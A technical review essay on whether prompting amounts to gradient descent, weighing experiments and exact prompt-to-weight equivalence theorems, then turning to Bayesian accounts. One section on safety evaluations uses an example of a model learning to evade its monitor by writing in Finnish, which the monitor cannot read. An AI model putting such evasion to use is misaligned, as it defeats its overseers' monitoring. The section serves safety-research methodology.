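The argument starts from the identity behind von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer construction. Training a linear layer by gradient descent adds $\sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$ to its output for a new input $x$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $e_i$ is its error signal scaled by the learning rate. This sum is exactly linear attention with the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues credit the identity to Aizerman and colleagues (1964) and Irie and colleagues (2022).

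Dai and colleagues then apply the identity in reverse. They start from an attention head in a language model, remove the softmax, and separate the demonstration tokens $x'_i$ from the tokens $x_j$ of the new input:

$$\Big(\underbrace{\sum_j W_V x_j (W_K x_j)^{\top}}_{W_{\text{ZSL}}} + \underbrace{\sum_i W_V x'_i (W_K x'_i)^{\top}}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}\Big)\, q$$

The first matrix is the one the head would apply if the prompt contained no demonstrations ("zero-shot learning"). They treat the second as an update to the first and call the value vectors $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

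Without the softmax, simple algebra splits the attention sum into a term for the demonstrations and a term for the new input's own tokens, for any weights. But removing the softmax is an approximation that matters here, because softmax weights add up to one. If the demonstrations receive 80% of a head's attention, only 20% remains for the new input's own tokens. With softmax attention, demonstrations therefore shrink the original term as well as adding a new one.

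Calling $W_V x'_i$ a "meta-gradient" is an interpretation. In gradient descent, $e_i$ depends on how wrong the model is about example $i$. If a demonstration labels "a delightful film" as positive and the model already gives that label a probability near 1, a gradient step hardly changes the weights. In the attention formula, $W_V x'_i$ is a linear function of the token's activation. The derivation involves no loss or target, so a head with random weights would also have a $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$.

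The value vectors might still contain error signals, because earlier layers could have compared the label with the model's own prediction of it. Von Oswald and colleagues chose their matrices to produce this kind of comparison, but whether pretraining produces anything similar is an empirical question.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested their interpretation on two pretrained GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text classification datasets. They designed the fine-tuning to resemble prompting as closely as possible. It changed only the key and value matrices, used the prompt's demonstrations (at most 32) as training examples, and took one step on each in the order of the prompt. They picked the best of seven random sets of demonstrations and the best learning rate by validation accuracy. The smaller model's accuracies, in percent, were:

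| Dataset | No demonstrations | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment, two labels) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five labels) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| MR (film reviews) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| CB (does a statement follow?) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the two models, often by a wide margin. On SST2, fine-tuning improved the smaller model by 3.4 points and prompting improved it by 22.2. If the prompt amounted to this kind of fine-tuning, the last two columns should be roughly the same.

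The evidence for similarity comes from four other measures. One is the percentage of questions that the model gets right with prompting, among those it gets wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning. This averaged 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, but any accurate method would score well. On SST2, prompting raised the smaller model's accuracy so much that it must have corrected at least 75% of the original errors, whichever ones fine-tuning corrected. Compared with that 75%, the reported 92% is weak evidence of a common mechanism, especially as the errors that fine-tuning corrects are probably the easy ones.

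Another measure is the cosine similarity between the changes that prompting and fine-tuning make to each attention layer's output. Dai and colleagues found that it averaged 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, compared with almost exactly zero for random changes. The directions of the two changes are therefore related, but a cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is not far from perpendicular.

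The remaining two measures compare attention weights. The prompted model's weights on the new input's tokens had a similarity of 0.34 to those of the original smaller model and 0.44 to those of the fine-tuned one. The order of the demonstration tokens by attention was weakly similar under the two procedures, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21.

Dai and colleagues also tested a version of momentum, which averages in past gradients and often improves gradient descent. They reasoned that if value vectors are gradients, a similar average of past values should improve attention. They trained two 350-million-parameter models from scratch, and the one with "momentum" averaged 54.7% on six in-context tasks, against 51.9% for the ordinary one. However, the modification also gives recent tokens extra weight, which they note earlier work had found helpful, so the improvement would make sense even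 if value vectors had nothing to do with gradients.

### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and obtained nearly the same average similarity between changes in attention output, 0.187. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to length one before subtracting, which can create similarity between unrelated changes. Without the rescaling, the average fell to 0.102.

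They also replaced the measure of attention weights. The original compared the weights themselves, which look alike partly because both procedures start from the same model. The corrected version compares only the changes. They then ran both measures on a network with random weights, and on one that kept the trained embeddings and normalization layers but had random weights elsewhere. Averaging their scores over the five datasets they used for this gives:

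| Similarity to fine-tuning | Trained | Random except embeddings and normalization | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the first row, prompting and fine-tuning change a random network's attention outputs in directions as similar as in the trained model, even though a random network can't learn from its prompt. The similarity is therefore not evidence of an algorithm that pretraining produced. It may arise because both procedures pass the same tokens through the same matrices.

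The second row supports Dai and colleagues better. The trained model scores higher on average and beats both random networks on three of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues' main finding, that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, therefore holds for attention outputs but not for attention weights. Even so, 0.22 is a low score for two procedures that are supposed to be the same.

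Deutch and colleagues also object that information flows differently during in-context learning than during fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, the computation in layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4. They call this restriction "layer causality." Fine-tuning computes the error at the final output and sends it back through all the layers, so the change to layer 5 depends on every layer above it.

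To test whether this matters, Deutch and colleagues devised a form of gradient descent that obeys the restriction. It converts each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction, as if the model ended there, and uses the error of that prediction to update that layer alone. Averaged over all six datasets, similarity to prompting rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. The improvement may have other causes, since this version also makes much larger updates. The researchers describe their results as mixed.

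The layer objection rules out ordinary fine-tuning carried out layer by layer, but I don't think it rules out every version of the claim.

Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) showed how a large transformer could in principle carry out the backward pass of a much smaller one within its own forward pass. Deutch and colleagues know of no evidence that real language models do this.

### LLaMA-7B with one to eight demonstrations

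Shen and colleagues tested a larger model, LLaMA-7B, on AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE (which asks whether one sentence follows from another). They prompted the model with 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations. They also fine-tuned copies of it on the same demonstrations for 200 epochs (passes through the examples) at four learning rates. They then compared the prompted original with the fine-tuned copies, which received only the new input.

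Accuracy is the share of examples for which the correct label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so an irrelevant word counts as an error. Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable next tokens that two models have in common, and a third measure also accounts for the probabilities of the shared tokens. For comparison, Shen and colleagues measured how much the prompted model's outputs overlap when the same demonstrations come in a different order.

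Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Reordering the prompt changed the ten most probable tokens less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. In a further test on AGNews, the gap stayed about the same as model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters across four models.

The match was closest with a single demonstration, where one of the fine-tuned copies reached nearly the same accuracy as prompting on each dataset. But the settings that gave the best match varied by dataset, and the best-matching copy's output probabilities were still very different from the prompted model's. A second demonstration also typically improved prompting much more than fine-tuning.

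Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 512 raised its accuracy from 0.42 to 0.69 on AGNews, from 0.36 to 0.65 on RTE, from 0.49 to 0.75 on SST-2 and from 0.39 to 0.72 on CB.

According to Shen and colleagues, fine-tuning on 512 examples gives accuracy comparable to prompting with only a few. They suggest that the prompted model recognizes a task it has already learned, while gradient descent learns the task from the examples and overfits when there are only eight. This is plausible, but 200 passes over eight examples are likely to cause overfitting. Dai and colleagues' single pass with a tuned learning rate is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than prompting.

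Fine-tuned copies with different learning rates and numbers of epochs also had little overlap with one another. "Gradient descent" covers many procedures with different results, so a mismatch with the ones Shen and colleagues tried doesn't rule out all the others. This variety also leaves the original claim imprecise, because nobody has specified in advance which learning rate and how many steps a prompt should correspond to.

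### The order of the demonstrations

The order of the examples has no effect on full-batch gradient descent. Shen and colleagues measured how much order affects prompting by putting the same eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders and recording how much the output probabilities varied. Prompted LLaMA-7B was much more sensitive to order than any of its fine-tuned copies, and Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern. In-context learning in these models is therefore not exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

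Deutch and colleagues reply that taking the examples one at a time removes the difficulty, and that Dai and colleagues had done so. Suppose two examples pair the input 1 with different answers, first 2 and then 4. Starting from $W = 0$ with a step size of 0.5, sequential descent moves $W$ to 1 and then to 2.5. In the opposite order, it moves $W$ to 2 and leaves it there. A full-batch step gives 1.5 in either order.

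Shen and colleagues tested two methods that process examples in small batches, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found both much less sensitive to example order than prompting. But they measured sensitivity only every 20 epochs, and it declined as training went on. Dai and colleagues make only one pass through the examples, when order should matter most. The order experiment therefore leaves Dai and colleagues' version of the claim largely untested, although their own accuracy figures count against it.

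### Looking for the constructed weights

Shen and colleagues also looked for signs of the smaller model that von Oswald and colleagues place inside a transformer. At LLaMA's size, that construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.

This objection is weak because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream, and adjusting every matrix to match, would fill the constructed matrices with non-zero numbers without changing any predictions. They also observed that GPT-J's weights kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its in-context accuracy hardly changed, but this is weak evidence for a similar reason, since many different sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

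Shen and colleagues tested directly for a smaller model inside LLaMA by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, chosen from either the last four layers or the middle of the network. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting remained. They acknowledge that they could not search every possible part of the network, because there are astronomically many.

More fundamentally, this test doesn't match von Oswald and colleagues' account. In that account, the smaller model has its own inputs and its own squared error, and its updates exist only in the activations. Fine-tuning a value matrix to predict the label token uses a different error and changes LLaMA's weights. A proper test would have to identify the smaller model's inputs and answers inside LLaMA, and then check whether the activations change as they would under a gradient step. The evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim that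 a prompt fine-tunes the whole model is much stronger than the evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' more modest claim.

### Surprising sentences have larger effects

The best evidence on the other side concerns the error signal that the attention formula left unexplained. Learning is error-driven if larger prediction errors lead to larger updates, as in gradient descent. In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) looked for error-driven learning with a method from the psychology of language.

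English speakers can say "gave the judge a book" or "gave a book to the judge". After hearing one of these forms, people become more likely to use it themselves, which psychologists call structural priming. The effect is stronger when the verb rarely takes the form they heard. This is the inverse frequency effect, and error-driven learning explains it easily. Let $p$ be the probability that a learner assigns to the form it is about to read, and let $s$ be a general preference for that form, added to the log-odds for every verb. One gradient step on the log-probability of the form raises $s$ by

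$$\Delta s = \eta\,(1 - p)$$

A form that the learner expected with probability 0.2 therefore has four times the effect of one it expected with probability 0.8.

Zhou and colleagues put one sentence in the prompt and measured how it changed the model's preference between the two forms of a second sentence, which shared no words with the first. They used 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of sentences. All the models showed priming, but the three GPT-2 models, with 85 to 708 million parameters, showed no inverse frequency effect. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters showed the effect in some conditions. The 13-billion version and GPT-3's davinci-002, which they list at 175 billion parameters, showed it for both forms when the recipient was a pronoun ("gave him a book"). When the recipient was a noun, the larger models had a trend in the same direction, but every 95% confidence interval included zero.

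The effect is also modest. In davinci-002, going from one extreme of verb preference to the other would change the later preference by about 8 percentage points. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) independently reports an inverse frequency effect that depends on the verb.

As a check, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on single sentences and found the inverse frequency effect, which they treat as confirmation that gradient descent produces it. But the same model showed no such effect when the sentence was in its prompt. This was the only model on which they tried both procedures. They did not fine-tune the larger models, in which prompting does produce the effect.

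An error-driven update need not be a gradient step, either. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a narrow Gaussian prior over the general preference $s$, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. After the learner reads the form, its most probable value of $s$ is approximately $\tau^2(1 - p)$. This is the gradient formula with $\tau^2$ in place of $\eta$, so the inverse frequency effect can't distinguish this Bayesian update from a gradient step. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that in-context learning is error-driven in the case they studied. Their inference also relies on the view, taken from psycholinguistics, that only error-driven learning can produce the effect.

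Later work on the same sentences found a possible internal trace of the error. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) reports that steering vectors taken from such prompts contain an error signal, but that adding them to a model does not reproduce the error-driven update.

### What a failed prediction leaves behind

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) found that only part of a model's adaptation to its context is error-driven. The study used garden-path sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first assumes that the man hunted the deer, then has to abandon that reading at "ran". An error-driven learner should afterwards expect this kind of object less, because that expectation has just proved wrong.

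Ding found two opposite effects across 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Many models adapted towards the correct structure, and adapted more when the word that exposed the mistake was more surprising. In some models this held even when the sentences were identical up to that word, so the difference must have come from the error itself. But the models also became more likely to repeat the failed reading, treating the noun in a later sentence as an object. On average this effect was 76% as large as after a sentence in which the noun was an object. It was larger when the model had more strongly expected an object, which is the opposite of what error-driven learning predicts.

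The architecture helps explain the second effect. The model computes its activations for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and can't revise them afterward, but later words can still attend to them. Ding replaced these activations with ones from a version of the sentence that has a comma after "hunted". This removed about 63% of the effect across nine models, and almost all of it in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activations for the rest of the sentence left the effect intact. A prompted model thus both adapts in response to errors and reuses what it computed earlier, and gradient descent describes at most the adaptation.

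### Evidence from larger models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Dai and colleagues' or Shen and colleagues' comparison on a model above 7 billion parameters in 2025 or 2026. The priming experiments include much larger models, but they test for an error-driven update and don't compare prompting with fine-tuning in those models.

Some large models are good enough at regression to rule out the simplest version of the gradient account. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained models 50 demonstrations as text. Each demonstration had three input numbers, only one of which affected the answer. Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 2.26 for GPT-4 and 0.12 for ordinary linear regression.

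The hidden weight in these problems ranged from 0 to 100. With Ahn and colleagues' best fixed step size, a single gradient step from zero leaves a typical error of about 27% of the weight, or 14 when the weight is 50. Claude 3 Opus was about a hundred times more accurate. But several gradient steps, Newton's method or the least-squares formula could also reach that accuracy. Vacareanu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions but did not test which algorithm produced them.

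Recent work on fine-tuning does not assume the equivalence holds. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to train models so that gradient updates have the same effect as a prompt, which would be unnecessary if the updates already had that effect. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) starts from reports that fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at learning other tasks from demonstrations, and calls the interaction between fine-tuning and in-context learning "not fully understood".

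## Prompts rewritten as weight changes

Dai and colleagues had to remove the softmax to write a prompt as a weight change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact equivalence that keeps the softmax. They delete part of the prompt and change the MLP weights in a transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP) so that the block's output stays the same. Because this works for any prompt and almost any weights, trained or not, it reveals little about how models learn.

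### The theorem for one block

Only attention moves information between positions. Deleting part of the prompt can therefore affect the MLP at the current position only through the output of the attention layer there. Let $a_C$ be that output with the full prompt, $a$ the output after the deletion, and $\delta = a_C - a$ the difference. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. If a changed matrix $W + M$ turns $a$ into the same vector that $W$ makes from $a_C$, then everything later in the MLP is the same too. The requirement is

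$$(W + M)\,a = W a_C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad M a = W\delta$$

Many matrices satisfy it. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$M = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $M$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$. Every row of $M$ is a multiple of $a^{\top}$, so $M$ has rank one and maps any vector perpendicular to $a$ to zero. The only condition is that $a$ isn't zero.

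Suppose the attention output is $(3, 1)$ with the prompt and $(1, 1)$ without it, so $\delta = (2, 0)$, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the prompt, the MLP computes $W a_C = (5, 10)$. Without it, the result would be $(3, 4)$. Since $W\delta = (2, 6)$ and $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 2$, the formula gives

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + M)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

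The changed MLP now computes $(5, 10)$ without the prompt.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream (a skip connection), so the deletion removes $\delta$ from that path too. Dherin and colleagues restore it by adding $\delta$, which is $(2, 0)$ in the example, to the bias at the end of the MLP.

The same procedure extends to a stack of blocks. Patching the first block makes its output correct, so the second block receives the correct input and can be patched in turn, and so on to the last. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. With the patches in place of the prompt, the blocks' outputs matched those with the prompt to about one part in a million.

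*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result from the last token to every position and adjusts it to the usual placement of layer normalization. The paper confirms the extended result on a 5-layer regression transformer. Each position needs its own patch, so reproducing a block's output at ten positions takes ten different versions of the MLP.

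### Gemma, Llama and other modern blocks

Many recent language models have no bias at the end of the MLP to hold the correction for the residual stream. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) shows where else the correction can go. These models also use gated MLPs, which multiply the input by two matrices instead of one, and each matrix gets a rank-one patch of the kind described above.

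In Llama, Mistral and Falcon, the MLP ends with another weight matrix, and a further rank-one patch to it adds $\delta$ to the output. Gemma normalizes the MLP's output and then multiplies each entry by a trained scale, so Goldwaser and colleagues change the scales instead. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses several MLPs, called experts, and the model takes a weighted sum of their outputs. If two experts have weights 0.6 and 0.2, adding $\delta/0.8$ to each one's output changes the total by exactly $\delta$.

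The construction can fail if the final normalization has no trainable scale, because the MLP's output then has a fixed length and can't absorb $\delta$ if $\delta$ is too large. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

The researchers ran the numerical checks on Gemma 3, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and on Falcon-7B. For Llama, Mistral and mixture-of-experts models, they give only the proof. In one test, they prompted Gemma for a Mars weather forecast delivered by a slightly annoyed robot. The original model generated its answer with the prompt in its context. The patched model received no prompt, but for every new token the researchers computed new weights that incorporated the prompt and all the text generated so far. Whenever the two models produced different tokens, the patched model continued from the original's token.

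With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, agreement in Gemma fell to 87.5% because the formula for the scales includes a division. If attention has to contribute 2 to an entry where the normalized MLP output is 0.001, the scale must rise by 2,000, which magnifies every rounding error. A version that puts most of the correction into the preceding matrix restored full agreement. Falcon doesn't need this division and matched perfectly even in bfloat16. The patches also worked when the context included an image.

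### Why the rewriting cannot fail

These checks test the arithmetic rather than a hypothesis about Gemma or Falcon. Computing the patch requires first running the model with the prompt and recording $a_C$, so the patch reproduces an answer that is already known. An imperfect match could only come from a rounding error or a mistake in the code.

The rank of the patch also follows from general linear algebra rather than from anything specific to transformers, although Dherin and colleagues call it surprising. A rank-one matrix can always turn one given non-zero vector into any other. In the example, replacing the column $(2, 6)$ with $(97, -11)$ would make the MLP compute $(100, -7)$, even if no prompt ever produced that result. The same formula works with a recurrent network in place of attention.

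The location of the patch is also a choice. Goldwaser and colleagues could in principle leave the earlier layers unchanged and absorb the whole prompt in the last one, although this is numerically unreliable. They prefer small patches spread over many layers. Nothing in the model determines which version is right, because the model never carries out any of them. Goldwaser and colleagues say that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

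Dherin and colleagues also add the prompt's tokens one at a time and show that the resulting sequence of weights has the form of gradient descent. But any sequence has this form if the loss can change at every step, as they note in a remark on their proposition. For example, the numbers 5, 7, 4 are gradient descent with a step size of 1, first on the loss $-2w$ and then on the loss $3w$. The losses are meaningful only if they measure error on a task. They do with linear attention and hand-picked weights, where the result is one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. But this shows only that such weights exist, as in von Oswald and colleagues' result.

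Some properties of the patches do depend on the network. In a transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the patches with the changes that stochastic gradient descent makes to the same MLP weights on the same examples. The two reduced test error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This result was not guaranteed, so it is some evidence that the match comes from training, though only in a small regression model. A comparison with random weights, like Deutch and colleagues', would show how much of the alignment comes from training. In the same regression setting, each further example changed the patch less when the context layer was attention. With a recurrent layer of similar size, the patches did not converge.

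### One patch for many tokens

A single fixed weight change cannot always replace a prompt for all the tokens that might follow it, even in two dimensions.

Suppose that the prompt in the earlier example shifts the attention output by $(2, 0)$ whatever the current token is. For a second token with $a = (1, -1)$, the first patch does nothing, because $(1, -1)$ is perpendicular to the first token's $(1, 1)$. The matrix with rows $(2, 0)$ and $(6, 0)$ works for both tokens. But for a third token with $a = (0, 1)$, it produces no change, when the change should be $(2, 6)$. No matrix works for all three tokens, because any matrix that produces the same change for the first two vectors produces no change for their difference, and $(0, 1)$ is half that difference. Adding the fixed vector $(2, 0)$ to the attention output would work for every token here, but only because the example assumes that the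 shift is always the same.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for the best compromise in a real language model. They run the model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, and record $a_i$ and $\delta_i$ for each token. For the residual stream they use the mean of the $\delta_i$, which is a steering vector of the familiar contrastive kind. For the MLP they choose the matrix $M$ that minimizes

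$$\sum_i \lVert M a_i - W\delta_i \rVert^2$$

They do this layer by layer, adapting the formulas to Gemma's gates and normalization. If the patch encodes the instruction, it should also work on new inputs.

All the tests used Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and most patches came from only five or ten examples. The scores below are percentages. Translation scores measure similarity in meaning to the correct word, and the others measure accuracy.

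| Instruction | Prompted | Patched, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a word from French | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate a word from Spanish | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The arithmetic results slightly overstate the patched model's accuracy, because Mazzawi and colleagues report the best test score over ten steps of patching. When rewriting toxic comments, the patched model removed about as much toxicity as the prompted one (6.2% of its outputs remained toxic, against 6.7%) but kept less of the original meaning. The most striking result is that the patched model lost two fifths of the accuracy on capitals, even though it had already learned them in pretraining and the patch had to convey only what the question was.

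Mazzawi and colleagues also tried to store new information. They put a made-up dictionary of keys and values in the prompt and asked for the value of a key. They tested the patch on the question wordings they had used to compute it and on three new ones, such as asking what the dictionary stores under a given key.

| Entries | Prompted | Patched, same wordings | Patched, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
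| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 100 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 100 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 100 | 91 | 42.7 |

The patch for 32 entries performs nearly as well as the prompt on the original questions, but its score drops when the questions are reworded. The paper gives no prompted score for the new wordings, so harder questions may explain part of the drop, but a reworded lookup in a short list shouldn't be much harder for a model that can read the list. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, and better regularization might reduce it. For now, the exact equivalence between prompts and weight changes holds one token at a time, while a fixed weight change only approximates the prompt, and how well it does so depends heavily on the task.

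### Fine-tuning as a shift in activations

Fine-tuning produces one fixed weight change by design, and one can also ask the reverse question, whether a shift in activations could replace it. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare the two for small changes. A gated MLP computes

$$W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

where $h$ is its input, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If something shifts $h$ by $\Delta h$, the MLP's output changes through the two products $W_g \Delta h$ and $W_u \Delta h$. If fine-tuning changes the weights instead, $(\Delta W_g) h$ and $(\Delta W_u) h$ take their places in the formula, and there is one additional term, $(\Delta W_d)\, m$. A shift before the MLP has nothing that corresponds to this last term, whereas a shift after the MLP can supply it.

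Even the first two terms match only if a single $\Delta h$ reproduces both. This is always true of the patches that replace a prompt, because Goldwaser and colleagues computed both patches from the shift that attention caused in the MLP's input. Fine-tuning can change $W_g$ and $W_u$ independently, and then usually no single $\Delta h$ reproduces both terms. A prompt's effect on an MLP is therefore more restricted than fine-tuning's.

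Adila and colleagues recommend applying the shift after the whole block, where it can also make up for changes to attention. They trained small add-on networks that compute a shift at every layer from the current activations. On six benchmarks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, although the add-ons had at most 0.04% as many trainable weights. These shifts vary with the input. When they instead trained a fixed vector for each layer, the average shortfall was between 1.7 and 4.7 points, and Qwen 3 4B fell 11.8 points short on ListOps, a test with long nested lists. Adila and colleagues also warn that their analysis may not hold for large changes.

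Models may also differ in how much a shift before the MLP can achieve. Informal experiments replaced a model's activations at this point, one layer at a time, with those of a fine-tuned copy. In Llama, this moved the answers towards the copy's at many layers. In Gemma, it had almost no effect after the first layer, but the same intervention after the MLP worked, so something inside Gemma's MLPs seems to block the signal. The cause is unknown. The two models use different nonlinear functions, but the quantities through which these functions act are similar in size. If whatever blocks the signal also weakens shifts that come from a prompt, Gemma might make less use of demonstrations than Llama does, but this is speculation.

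In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive steering vectors directly from fine-tuning. They start from LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that restricts each weight change to a low rank, and multiply the change by a strength $s$. For each prompt, the rate at which a layer's activations change as $s$ rises from zero gives a direction. They average these directions over many prompts. According to their abstract, the resulting vectors control behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods.

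Their error bounds cover two sources of error in the translation. One is treating the activations as a linear function of the strength $s$, and the bound on this error grows with $s^2$. The other is averaging the shifts. If a weight change multiplies an activation by $1 + s$, the right shift is $s$ where the activation is 1 and $3s$ where it is 3, so the average, $2s$, is wrong in both places. Mazzawi and colleagues face the same problem when they average the shifts caused by a prompt.

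### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

When the information is in the prompt, attention can retrieve it separately for each question, and the equivalent weight change is different each time. Fine-tuning makes a single weight change before the questions are known. The exact theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to generalize the same way from information in its prompt as from fine-tuning on that information.

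*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares the two methods using datasets built from information that the models could not have learned in pretraining. The researchers gave models selected parts of this information, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and then tested them on questions that required various kinds of generalization. The fine-tuned models sometimes generalized surprisingly narrowly, and in-context learning did better in some cases.

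The researchers reduced the problem by having a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalization on their own datasets and on other benchmarks. The result suggests that fine-tuning can store such conclusions when they appear in the data, but often fails to make them available when they only follow from it.

This is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on eight examples did much worse than prompting with them. It is also consistent with the dictionary experiment, although Mazzawi and colleagues computed their patches by least squares rather than by fine-tuning.

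*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to adapt a model, rates prompting as mixed in both reliability and generalization because its results depend on the prompt's wording and the order of its examples. Fine-tuning is usually more reliable than prompting on the task it targets, but it can damage other abilities and change behaviour in unintended ways, whereas a prompt's influence ends when someone removes it.

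### Prompted models as stand-ins for trained ones

Suppose safety researchers want to know whether a model trained on documents about its own monitoring would learn to evade the monitor. Training is slow and expensive, so they put the documents in the prompt instead and observe what the model does. The theorem turns the prompt into a weight change with exactly the same effect, but that change is different for every token, and computing it requires the documents. The theorem does not justify the shortcut, because it does not imply that training on the documents would lead to similar weights.

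Testing a prompted model in place of a fine-tuned one could exaggerate the danger. Suppose one document mentions that the monitor reads only English and another mentions that the model writes good Finnish. A prompted model has both facts in its context and may combine them. A model fine-tuned on the same documents might be able to repeat each fact without connecting them. The two models would probably behave more alike if the training data also stated that the monitor can't read the model's Finnish, since adding inferences to fine-tuning data has been successful.

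A study that only adds the documents to the prompt of a monitoring test could also miss dangers, because fine-tuning may change how a model behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with the documents. Similarly, a detector of bad behaviour developed on prompted models might not work on trained ones, because it might respond to traces of the documents that later tokens pick up through attention, and a trained model doesn't have the documents in its context.

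Prompting a model shows what its existing weights can do when this information is available. For some risks that is the right test, because an AI agent may come across such documents while it works and so receive the information through its prompt. To draw conclusions about training, researchers would need to fine-tune at least a few models on the same material and compare them with the prompted ones. The comparison should include reworded questions and questions that require combining several facts. On the original wordings of the 32-entry dictionary, the patched model was only 9 points behind the prompted one, and researchers who tested only those wordings would have concluded that the two were nearly interchangeable.

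## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Shen and colleagues suggested that a prompted model recognizes a task it has already learned, and the Bayesian account makes this idea precise. Pretraining gives the model a set of possible tasks, each with a prior probability, and the demonstrations are evidence about which task is in the prompt. A few demonstrations can be enough because the model only has to identify the task, not learn it from scratch.

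### Hidden concepts in text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved the theorem behind this account. They assume that every document has a hidden concept $\theta$ that determines what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Their example of a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". If the model fits the distribution of documents exactly, its probability for the next word $y$ is

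$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

(With a continuous range of concepts, the sum becomes an integral.) The last factor is the posterior probability of each concept. If the posterior concentrates on the concept that the demonstrations share, the model answers "Polish".

Xie and colleagues show that the posterior does concentrate by comparing each wrong concept $\theta$ with the right one, $\theta^*$. After $n$ demonstrations, the prompt is $\exp(n \cdot r_n)$ times as probable under $\theta$ as under $\theta^*$, where $r_n$ is the average log-ratio per demonstration. If $r_n$ is −0.5, this factor is 0.61 after one demonstration, 0.08 after five and 0.00005 after twenty.

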